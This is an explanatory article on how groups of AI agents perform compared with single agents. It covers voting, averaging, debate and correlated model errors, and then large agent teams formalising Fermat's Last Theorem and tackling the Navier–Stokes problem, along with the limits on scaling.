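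Only the 27-billion-parameter model formed hubs regularly. The smaller Qwen models and one from another family never did, and a model with 120 billion parameters did so in fewer than 5% of runs, so size alone doesn't explain hub formation.

### Groups that train on their own work

He and colleagues then trained models on the messages their groups had written, without telling the models which answers were correct. They kept a member's opening message only if it stated all of that member's private facts and took no position on the answer. The next generation of models trained on these messages and could write messages to train the generation after it.

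On 196 new hidden-profile tasks, groups running a 9-billion-parameter model started 25 points below pass@*n*. The first trained generation was 3 points below and the second was 16 points above. The 4- and 27-billion-parameter models also improved twice, though the second generation of the 27-billion-parameter model improved by using fewer tokens and was about as accurate as the first. To check that the second generation had learned something from the first, the researchers trained a control version on messages from the original model. With the 9-billion-parameter model, the second generation beat its control by 19 points, and by an average of 12 when they repeated the training.

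In a variant with a longer debate, training improved the groups without making their members better at deciding. An agent with all the facts scored 93% both before and after the first round of training, while the group's accuracy rose by about 18 points on tasks that its members could solve alone. The members had learned to tell each other what they knew. The researchers had decided that a message was worth keeping if it stated the sender's facts, so the members can hardly be said to have discovered this for themselves.

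Three longer experiments also began with four 9-billion-parameter agents:

- On puzzles about rearranging blocks, accuracy rose from 61% to 95% over four generations. Single agents improved too, from 42% to 77%, and there was no comparison with agents that had trained alone, so the gain may not belong to the group.
- On new hidden-profile tasks, accuracy rose from 51% to 89% over five generations. An agent working alone stayed below 18%. In a similar run, groups that trained together stayed far ahead of agents that had trained on their own solo work.
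- In the cooperative card game Hanabi, the original agents lost every game and scored 0 out of 25. After six generations they scored about 4.5, which is still poor. The last two improvements were small enough that chance could explain them.

Another experiment compared ways to reward the members of a group. Four agents with 4 billion parameters searched technical documents for passages that contradicted each other. Before training, 33% of the contradictions they reported were ones the researchers had planted. Training that rewarded each agent for its own success lowered this share to 12%, because the agents reported many more pairs and most were wrong. Giving the whole team the same reward lowered it to 15%. The researchers then used Shapley values, a method from game theory that rewards each member according to how much it adds to every possible combination of the others. This splits the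 credit for a finding among the agents that reported it and penalizes each agent for its own false claims. The share rose to 58%, although the group still found only 9% of the planted contradictions. The experiment supports the earlier point about Bloom's loop, that a group learns what is good for it only if each member's reward depends on what that member does for the group.

### Synergy

A different kind of test measures whether the agents form a connected whole, regardless of how well they perform. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but none provides alone.

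For example, a corridor has a light switch at each end, and the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up, a rule that logicians call exclusive-or. If people leave the switches up or down at random, someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about whether the lamp is on, but someone who sees both knows.

Information theory divides what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

total information = unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + redundant + synergistic

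The redundant part is the information you could get from either source alone, as with two thermometers in the same room. For the lamp, the total is one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, and all of it is synergistic.

Riedl tested for synergy with a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, and their numbers have to add up to a hidden target. They can't communicate and don't know how many are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

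Agents that all think alike fail at the game. If the target is 137 and all ten agents choose 13, the total is 130, which is too low. If they all then choose 14, the total is 140, which is too high. They can alternate between the two forever. To succeed, they have to choose different numbers from one another, for example with seven agents choosing 14 and three choosing 13.

Riedl ran 200 games with GPT-4.1 in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules and advice to keep guessing the middle of the remaining range. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. In the third, Riedl gave the agents personas and also told them to think about what the others might guess.

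He measured synergy in two ways. First, he tested whether two agents' current guesses together predicted their next guesses in a way that neither guess did alone. Second, he tested whether the group's total error predicted its next error better than the members' separate guesses did. Small samples can produce apparent synergy by chance, so he compared each result with results from shuffled versions of the same data.

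Both tests found signs of synergy when Riedl pooled the games. But on the test of the group's error, only about 3.5% of individual games gave a significant result, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The test of pairs found significant synergy in 37% of plain games, 44% of games with personas and only 18% of games in which agents thought about each other. Yet only this last condition passed a stricter comparison, which allowed for what agents would do if they simply followed the feedback. How much synergy the groups had therefore depends a good deal on how one analyses the data.

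Agents in the third condition, however, settled into the most distinct roles, and it was the only condition in which the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group.

However, the groups in the third condition didn't win significantly more often than the others. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups that had more of both early in the game did better. This makes sense because agents need to behave differently while still aiming at the same target. Results from four other models were mixed. Groups running Gemini 2.0 Flash won 60% of plain games, 75% of games with personas, and 71% when the agents also thought about each other. Groups running a small Llama model won 11%, 14% and 5.5% in the same three conditions. Agents running Qwen3 sometimes got stuck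 reasoning endlessly about what the others might be doing.

Synergy therefore doesn't show that a group is good at its task, and Riedl doesn't claim that his groups outperform a single agent. One agent that chose all ten numbers itself could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine rounds by halving the range each time. A group without synergy can still be useful. If four agents each read a different quarter of an archive and report what they find, each piece of information could be unique to one agent, and the group would still cover four times as much as any member in the same time.

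## Combining independent answers

Twenty independent attempts at a problem are very useful when a proof checker can pick out a correct one. Most questions have no such checker, so a group whose members never communicate needs a rule for combining their answers into one. The usual rules are to take a majority vote when the answers are choices and an average when they are numbers.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

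In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. He assumed that a question has two possible answers, that every voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the right one, and that the voters are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority of three is right if all three voters are right or exactly two are:

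*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

At *p* = 0.6 this is 0.216 + 0.432, or 64.8%. Nobody has learned anything from anybody else. The group does better because it is wrong only when at least two voters are wrong together, which happens less often than a mistake by any one of them. The gain grows with the number of voters:

| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, but all share one answer on half the questions |
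|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 62% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 79% |

When *p* is below 0.5, voting lowers accuracy. If a model answers a trick question incorrectly 60% of the time, a majority of 101 independent attempts will be wrong 98% of the time.

With more than two options, a voter can be wrong more often than right and still be useful. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that a large vote will almost certainly find the right answer if each voter is more likely to choose it than any other single answer. For example, a model that chooses the right answer 40% of the time and each of two wrong answers 30% of the time meets this condition.

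### When voters make the same mistakes

The last column of the table drops the assumption of independence. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, but on half the questions they all copy one shared answer, perhaps from the same website. On those questions a thousand votes are worth no more than one. On the other half, a large enough crowd is almost always right. Its overall accuracy therefore can't rise above

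0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8

however many people vote.

Voters can make the same mistakes without copying each other, for instance if they all learned from the same faulty textbook. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that a large crowd still finds the truth if shared influences reduce voters' reliability but never push it below 50%. If a shared influence makes most voters wrong on a question, the crowd gets that question wrong, however large it is.

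Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that voters' independence is in basic tension with their competence. For a given question and body of evidence, voters may be independent, but each is probably wrong if the evidence is misleading. Across many questions, each voter may be right more often than not, but the voters then tend to be wrong on the same questions.

Researchers often express the loss as an effective number of votes:

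*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the number of voters and *ρ* is the average correlation between two voters' errors. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates for a mathematics competition that eight attempts count as only 2.6 votes at a correlation of 0.3. A million attempts at the same correlation would count as about 3.3 votes.

This number describes how much the vote count varies by chance, and it can be a poor guide to accuracy. In the shared website example, the correlation is 0.5, so a huge crowd counts as two votes. Yet the crowd is right 80% of the time, while two independent voters who broke ties by coin toss would be right 60% of the time.

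### How often language models err together

Copies of one model are the least independent voters. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models stood in for individual voters, with five runs per person. Claude chose the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of people, and Llama did so for 84% to 90%. *Model Capability Dominates* reports that telling copies to use different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, didn't solve the problem.

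Models from different developers often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of combining their answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. A vote among better models may therefore be more accurate but correct fewer of their individual errors.

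Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli calculates that nine independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. The best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two similar sets of questions.

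The experiment counted an answer as right if most of 100 people had chosen it, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the nine models counted as only 2.7 independent votes even on pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, so using models from different companies didn't guarantee different mistakes.

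Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Changing the threshold, meaning how many members must approve, can help when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, as when accepting faulty code does more harm than rejecting good code. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 models on four tasks to choose this threshold. This lets the committee avoid the worse mistake more often, but it doesn't supply knowledge that all the members lack.

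### Averages and Page's identity

For numerical guesses, the social scientist Scott Page popularised an identity that shows exactly what a crowd gains from its differences:

crowd's squared error = average member's squared error − spread of the guesses

The crowd's guess is the average of its members' guesses. The spread is the average squared distance between each member's guess and the crowd's. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 90, 100 and 140, so that the crowd's guess is 110:

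| Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from 110 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 400 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 140 | 1,600 | 900 |
| Average | 567 | 467 |

The difference between the two averages is 100, which is the square of the crowd's error of 10. The crowd beats the average member but not the one who guessed 100.

The identity is true of any set of guesses, including random ones, so it isn't evidence that varied crowds are more accurate. If the third person had guessed 170, the spread would have risen to 1,267, but the crowd's guess would have moved to 120, twice as far from the truth. Variety helps when people err in opposite directions. Guesses of 80, 95 and 125 average 100, although nobody guessed that number.

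*Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026), a study of "artificial swarm intelligence", tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight estimation tasks, such as the cost of rebuilding New York's subway or a company's share price in 2024. Each model answered every task 30 times, and a mixed pool provided another 30 answers per task, ten from each model. Averaging reduced the error in almost every case. On the subway question, the mixed pool's individual answers were off by 110% on average, while their mean was off by 72%.

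But averaging could not have increased the error, because the mean of a set of guesses is never further from the truth than the guesses are on average. The two are equal only if no guesses fall on opposite sides of the truth. Beating every model's own average is a more demanding test, and the mixed pool passed it on only three of the eight tasks. No single model won more than three either, so the pool was a sensible choice for someone who didn't know which model to trust. Across all eight tasks, the pool's error averages 22%, compared with 29% for GPT-5, the best single model. Without the subway question, however, Gemini's error averages 12% and the pool's 15%.

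### Whether diversity beats ability

Page and the economist Lu Hong made a stronger claim in a 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They simulated solvers searching for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11. It checked the values that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher one, and stopped when none of its steps helped. Hong and Page compared two teams, one made up of the solvers that did best alone and the other picked at random. The solvers in a team took turns, each starting where the last had stopped, until none could find a higher value.

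The random team usually did better than the team of the best solvers. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places. Unlike voters, these solvers build on each other's progress, but similarity limits both groups in much the same way.

Hong and Page also proved a theorem along these lines, assuming that at least one type of solver could improve on any solution except the best one. In a large enough population, the top solvers are then all copies of the same type, while a random team almost certainly includes every type it needs.

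The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both results in her 2014 article *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* She gave a counterexample to the theorem as stated, and argued that a corrected version establishes very little because its assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. She thought the simulation showed the already well-known benefits of randomness rather than those of diversity.

The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the simulation, since a team chosen for its variety can do well without random selection. In another paper that year, Patrick Grim, Singer and others tried smoother landscapes, where neighbouring values are similar, and the best solvers often won. On a completely random landscape, success on one problem is a poor predictor of success on the next, so "ability" is partly luck. Thompson is right that the theorem can't support a general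 rule about hiring or democracy, but the simulation does show how a team of top performers can gain little from its extra members when they duplicate one another.

Combining different language models can help when they are about equally accurate, but when they are not, a majority vote can do worse than the best member. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested all 455 possible teams of three from a set of 15 models. On hard questions, the majority vote scored on average 10 percentage points below the team's best member, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. Among six models of similar accuracy, however, teams of three different models beat three answers from the best model by 2.7 points on average. The correlation between errors was 0.42 across those six models and 0.80 between repeated answers from the best one.

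### Whether debate adds anything to voting

A debate begins with the same independent answers as a vote, then lets the agents read and revise them. Choi and colleagues had five agents running the same model answer questions from seven test sets, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. They compared a vote on the first answers with several kinds of debate lasting two, three or five rounds. The average scores for two small models were:

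| Model | One agent | Best debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

The vote beat debate even though it used less computing. With Qwen, its lead depended heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the best debate method 76%. The two tied at about 73% on the other six sets. With Llama, the vote stayed ahead even when arithmetic was excluded.

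Choi and colleagues explain this with a model in which each agent's belief is like an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each answer. Suppose every agent's urn has six balls for the right answer and four for a wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, and whoever hears the answer adds a ball of that colour. With probability 0.6 the listener's share of right balls rises to 7/11, and with probability 0.4 it falls to 6/11. The expected share is

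0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

exactly what it was before. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. Debate moves individual agents towards the truth or away from it, but on average it changes nothing.

The urn argument assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If correct answers come with better reasons, debate can help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the urn argument with a rival theory in which agents use each other's responses to infer what a question is about. Under that theory, debate can beat the vote in some conditions.

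In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons influence agents. They showed agents correct and incorrect explanations of equal length, with the stated answers removed. The correct explanations moved the agents further towards the right answer, so the agents were doing more than counting answers.

The effect on accuracy was smaller. With a similar computing budget, debates among four agents running Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% on eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers. For a second model, OLMo-3-7B, the scores were 60.1% and 58.2%. Most of Qwen's gain came from 60 questions about morality, on which its score rose from 30% to 50%.

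Zhao and colleagues also found that debate can eliminate useful disagreement. They made slightly different agents by adding small random changes to a model's parameters. In one test with four agents, at least one agent initially gave the right answer to 84% of questions. After five rounds of debate, that share had fallen to 76%, while the majority's accuracy had risen from 72% to 76%. The agents now agreed, but on some questions the debate had persuaded the only correct agent to change its answer.

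### What pooling can reach

By pooling answers, a group can be more intelligent than any member in the sense of beating its best member over many questions. Each of Condorcet's three voters is right 60% of the time, while their majority is right 64.8% of the time. Pooling works best when the members are about equally good and make different mistakes.

A vote still can't score above pass@*n*, the share of questions on which at least one member is right. Chen found that all 67 models in a test, which came from 21 developers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no rule for choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%.

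That leaves a gap of 11 points, but closing it requires knowing which model to trust on each question. In a smaller test with 15 models, Chen tried four programs that chose a model for each question, and the best achieved only 9% of the possible gain. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.

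Multiple-choice tests can also overstate the room for improvement, because with enough models and only a few options, at least one model will often be right by luck. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong. When the models had to answer the same questions without options, there were ten that every model got wrong.

Unlike a vote, an average can be right when every member is wrong. If the true value is 100, for example, guesses of 80, 95 and 125 are all wrong, but their average is right. The group succeeds without any communication, although its success depends on errors that happen to cancel.

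Neither voting nor averaging lets a group do a kind of task that no member could do. Both methods combine complete answers, so every member must be able to attempt the whole task alone. If a task is too large for any member, the group has no answers to vote on or average until someone divides the task into parts.

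## Dividing a problem among many agents

A group can do a job that is too big for any of its members if somebody cuts it into pieces that one member can manage. Suppose 30 translators have a month to translate a 900-page novel. They need five steps, and each can go wrong:

1. They split the book into 30 parts. This fails if the parts depend on each other in a way nobody noticed, for instance if a nickname in chapter 2 sets up a pun in the last chapter.
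2. They assign the parts. Two people may start on the same one, or the chapter full of legal jargon may go to someone who knows no law.
3. They keep a shared record of who is doing what and how to translate recurring words. If people stop reading it, they repeat each other's work.
4. They check each part against the original. If a reviewer misses a mistake, other translators may copy it.
5. They recombine the parts. Thirty good translations still make a bad book if the hero talks like a duke in one chapter and a sailor in the next.

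AI teams have the same problems. Carlini's 16 agents worked well in parallel while each could fix a different failing test. Compiling the Linux kernel was one huge task, so they all hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by letting an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, so each agent could work on a different small set.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

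Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. In 1995 Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which is 129 pages long. Formalising the proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The formal version is far longer, because mathematicians skip steps they find obvious and rely on centuries of earlier results, most of which nobody has formalised. A community project began formalising the proof in 2024, and people expected it to take years.

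Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, describes how dozens of agents finished formalizing the theorem's proof in 11 days that August. They generated about six billion tokens and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Lean's main public library of mathematics. The researcher Tianyi Peng occasionally told them what to prioritise, but people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

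The first attempts failed because the shared record was inadequate. The agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that they duplicated work. These attempts still supplied about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate.

The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng's group at Columbia University had built. Prove2Me stores each theorem as a card and links it to the simpler statements it follows from. An agent that finds a theorem too hard can split it into smaller ones, and other agents can look up which pieces still need a proof. Each card also has a description in ordinary language, so agents can search for results to reuse.

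Prove2Me also let agents prove a theorem from its parts before anyone had proved the parts, so the team could work on both at once. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, shows that two of the deepest parts of the proof remained unproved until near the end. When the agents proved the last missing statement, at 10 pm on the eleventh day, all the proofs that depended on it were complete within seconds, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

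The disadvantage is that one of the unproved parts may be false, which makes everything built on it useless. Lean only rejects bad proofs, so agents could still spend days trying to prove a false statement. Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the last morning, one reviewer passed a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a bigger one), but a second agent found a counterexample by calculating a case that the first had only argued about.

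The agents were also bad at predicting how long pieces of work would take, which makes the work hard to assign well. One agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, until another noticed that it depended on a theorem the project had estimated would take months. Another step, estimated at weeks, took two hours and 16 minutes, mostly because an agent had already solved the hard part in an earlier proof.

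Recombining the pieces needed a separate check. Prove2Me accepted cards one at a time, so if theorem A relied on B and B relied on A, both could pass although neither had been proved. The team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and checked them for circular dependencies.

### The same proof in 28.7 hours

In November, Martin reported a second run without Prove2Me or a researcher giving directions:

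| | August run | November run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens generated | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | One lead, 999 helpers, a shared database and shared code |

The November agents had more to start from. They received 60 statements, the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also received the definitions these statements use, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved. Somebody had therefore divided part of the problem for them, and the lead had to divide the rest.

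Each agent wrote its proofs in a private copy of the code and submitted them to a shared version, where a grading program checked them. The database could handle 1,000 agents writing at once. The software sent the lead 19 reminders of how much time was left.

Hardware placed a more basic limit on the size of earlier teams. When the agents shared one computer, more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart because it ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Giving each agent its own virtual machine solved this, but the problem shows that a bigger team can fail for reasons unrelated to how well its members think or cooperate.

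The November team was at least ten times as large as the August one and finished in about a ninth of the time. It also had a different model and a head start, so this nearly proportional speedup may not be due to size alone. Much of the newer team's capacity seems to have gone unused. It generated a third as many tokens in a ninth of the time, so at least ten times as many agents wrote only about three times as much per hour. Some of them may have been waiting for Lean to finish checking, or for the lead to assign them work.

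### Ten thousand agents on an open problem

The agents in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) had to find a proof that nobody had published, whereas both Fermat teams had Wiles's argument to follow. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to speed up without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity, or a "blowup". The agents proved that it can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* counts the question among the six Millennium problems that had remained open since 2000.

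On 1 September, OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. Agents could communicate within their own group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.

In about 50 hours, one group of nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem by showing that a fluid with no viscosity (internal friction), which follows the Euler equations, can blow up without any outside force. OpenAI's researchers took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach. They moved agents over from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result, and switched them to a further trained version of the model when it became available. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each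 group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and had received ideas from other groups. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and check the proof.

Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents had done all of it, each would have averaged about three messages an hour and some 48,000 tokens per message, so they would have spent most of their time working alone. OpenAI's account doesn't describe how the 10,000 divided the problem, so readers can't tell whether they built the proof from many parts or one of them had the decisive idea.

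Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had been working on a closely related problem and had shown that the Euler equations can blow up when an outside force acts on the fluid. Buckmaster announced this result the night before OpenAI's release. According to Scientific American, he alleged that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI, whose researchers then used a language model to finish the work. The OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said that the model had solved its own Euler problem by totally different means. However, Scientific American also noted that OpenAI's proof of the full Navier–Stokes result used a method similar to that of the two mathematicians.

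OpenAI says it started after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and later realised that the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It acknowledges that they were first to solve their version of the Euler problem, and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work before the pair released it. It thinks anonymised data from the pair's use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but can't rule it out.

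The dispute affects how much of the discovery to credit to the 10,000 agents. Even a rumour that somebody has solved a famous problem is useful, because it suggests that a search is worthwhile. A hint about the method would be much more useful, since it could save the agents from exploring many approaches that fail.

### The missing comparison

Neither company reported a run in which one agent had the same total computation as the team, so we can't tell how much of either result came from the agents working together.

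For Fermat's Last Theorem, we can at least rule out the simplest alternative to dividing the work, which is to have 1,000 agents each attempt the whole proof alone. The November team generated about two million tokens per agent, too few for one agent to write out the team's proof of about 1.9 million lines. Dividing the work was therefore essential with that many tokens per agent, although a single agent with all two billion tokens might have managed it, given a few years and a good way to keep notes.

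*Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) simulates groups of agents and scores them by the share of steps they finish and by the best single result they find. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed every step, since one missing lemma would have left the theorem unproved. Navier–Stokes is different, because 13 million tokens per agent is enough for many attempts at a proof, and a search for a new idea needs only one agent to succeed. Independent attempts by 10,000 agents might therefore have done as well as 10,000 agents exchanging messages.

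Running the comparison at full scale would be expensive. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that the August tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of a similar model. The software developer Simon Willison estimates that OpenAI's whole effort, including the other problems, would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Executives put the actual cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). But researchers could choose a less famous theorem that 30 agents can formalise in a day and give it to a single agent for a month.

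### Which tasks gain from more agents

Smaller experiments do compare teams with single agents under controlled conditions. Kim and colleagues tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks were financial analysis, web research, workplace jobs, and planning how to craft objects in a Minecraft-like game.

The results depended mainly on whether the task could be divided. On financial analysis, a lead agent with helpers did about 81% better than a single agent, because one helper can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In the crafting game, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Each move uses up materials and changes what is possible next, so a second agent has little to do except discuss the first agent's moves. Kim and colleagues also estimated that errors grew 17.2-fold when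 agents worked independently and 4.4-fold when a lead reviewed the work.

Adding agents also helped less when the single agent was already good, and was unlikely to help once that agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a set of tasks. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* reports that this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of further tests on software and command-line tasks. The same analysis treats the threshold as a practical rule, not a general law. Its full statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in results, so much still depends on factors nobody has measured.

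The threshold suggests that better models will make today's teams unnecessary for many tasks. But people will then give the models harder tasks, and a single agent will again usually fail at them. A team that is no use for summarising a report can still be the only practical way to formalise a 129-page proof within two days.

### Amdahl's law

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that the part of a job that can't be divided limits how much extra processors can help. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, and *N* workers divide the rest equally, then

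speed-up = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

Suppose a job takes one worker 100 hours and 5% of it is serial. A thousand workers can finish the other 95 hours in about six minutes, but they still need five hours for the serial part. The whole job takes about 5.1 hours, which is about 20 times faster than one worker. Ten thousand workers would save only another five minutes.

The formula is optimistic because it leaves out the time workers spend communicating. It can also be too pessimistic, because people can sometimes reorganise a job to shrink its serial share. Prove2Me did this by letting agents prove a theorem before its parts had been proved.

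The estimate that one agent would have needed 3.3 years for Fermat's Last Theorem assumed that no agent was ever idle. By Amdahl's law, if 5% of the work had been serial, one agent could have done the job in less than a month. That is unlikely, because an agent writing 100 tokens a second would need about 230 days to write the team's two billion tokens. Either the serial share was well below 5%, or the team wrote a great deal that one agent wouldn't have had to write, such as messages and duplicated work.

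The philosopher Toby Ord has studied the combined effect of these losses. He found that four agents together needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to perform equally well, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475*. Each of the four therefore wrote about half as much as the single agent, so they could finish in about half the time. Using ten times as many agents improved performance as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Economists see a similar loss when more people work on the same research, and call it "stepping on toes".

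If the same rate continued for larger teams, it would give very different results from Amdahl's law:

| Agents | Amdahl's law, 5% serial | Ord's low estimate | Ord's high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 100 | 17 | 9 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 27 | 125 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 81 | 625 |

The first column of results gives the speed-up on a fixed job, and the other two give how many times as many tokens one agent would need to match the team. Ord's curves never stop rising, though they fall further and further behind the number of agents, while Amdahl's curve is almost flat after 1,000 agents. The curves are still fairly close together at ten agents, so small experiments can't show which is closer to the truth for large teams.

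### Speed or intelligence

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) accepts that more agents can solve many problems sooner. But he argues that the gains on harder problems, which he takes as the measure of intelligence, shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He disputes the idea that millions of AI researchers running in parallel could set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems faster and faster.

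Naam compares the gains measured in experiments with those assumed in forecasts of such an explosion, for 100 agents and for a billion, and finds the measured gains far smaller. He also summarises an earlier essay, in which he noted that OpenAI's token use per researcher had risen 124-fold while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. He estimated there that the effect of better AI on AI research was five to ten times too weak for that research to keep accelerating by itself.

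The figures about OpenAI are weak evidence about teams. AI experiments need scarce chips, so their number may stay low however many agents plan them. The agents may also have used the extra tokens to choose better experiments, which a count of experiments would not measure.

Naam's extrapolation to a billion agents depends heavily on the shape of the curve. His charts measure gains over a single agent, and the unit for each curve is its own gain from one to ten agents. If every tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, 100 agents gain two units and a billion gain nine. If every tenfold increase triples the total, as in Ord's low estimate, 100 agents gain four units and a billion gain nearly 10,000. The two curves therefore differ by a factor of two at 100 agents and about 1,000 at a billion. Naam says there is less experimental data than he would like.

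OpenAI's results could support either side. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. Navier–Stokes took up to 880,000 agent-hours, or up to 176 times as many, even though the agents started with the Euler result and received a better model partway through. Naam could argue that this was much more work for one more step in difficulty. His critics could answer that the larger team solved the harder problem, and that one agent might have needed a century, too long for anyone waiting for the answer.

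Speed also matters for the intelligence explosion, since a lab that does ten years of research in one year will have better models nine years sooner. Ord had hoped his estimate would be lower, but he concluded that large teams could make an explosion more likely. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that general intelligence may arrive through "societies of agents" that can do more than any one model. They support this with examples from the history of life, such as single cells joining into animals. But these examples don't answer Naam's point about diminishing returns, since a cell alone can do far less than an agent alone.

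Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, replied that he wasn't sure how much the argument matters while models keep improving so steadily. A better model is also a better member of a collective, and it may be better at managing one.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, expected people to spend years learning how to organise AI agents. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he was wrong and now thinks that organising work "is just one more thing AI can learn to do". An OpenAI agent started three agents by itself when he asked it to brainstorm ideas for an article, and thirteen when he described three teams in a few sentences. The Navier–Stokes project, where people did little coordinating for a team that exchanged 2.7 million messages, impressed him more.

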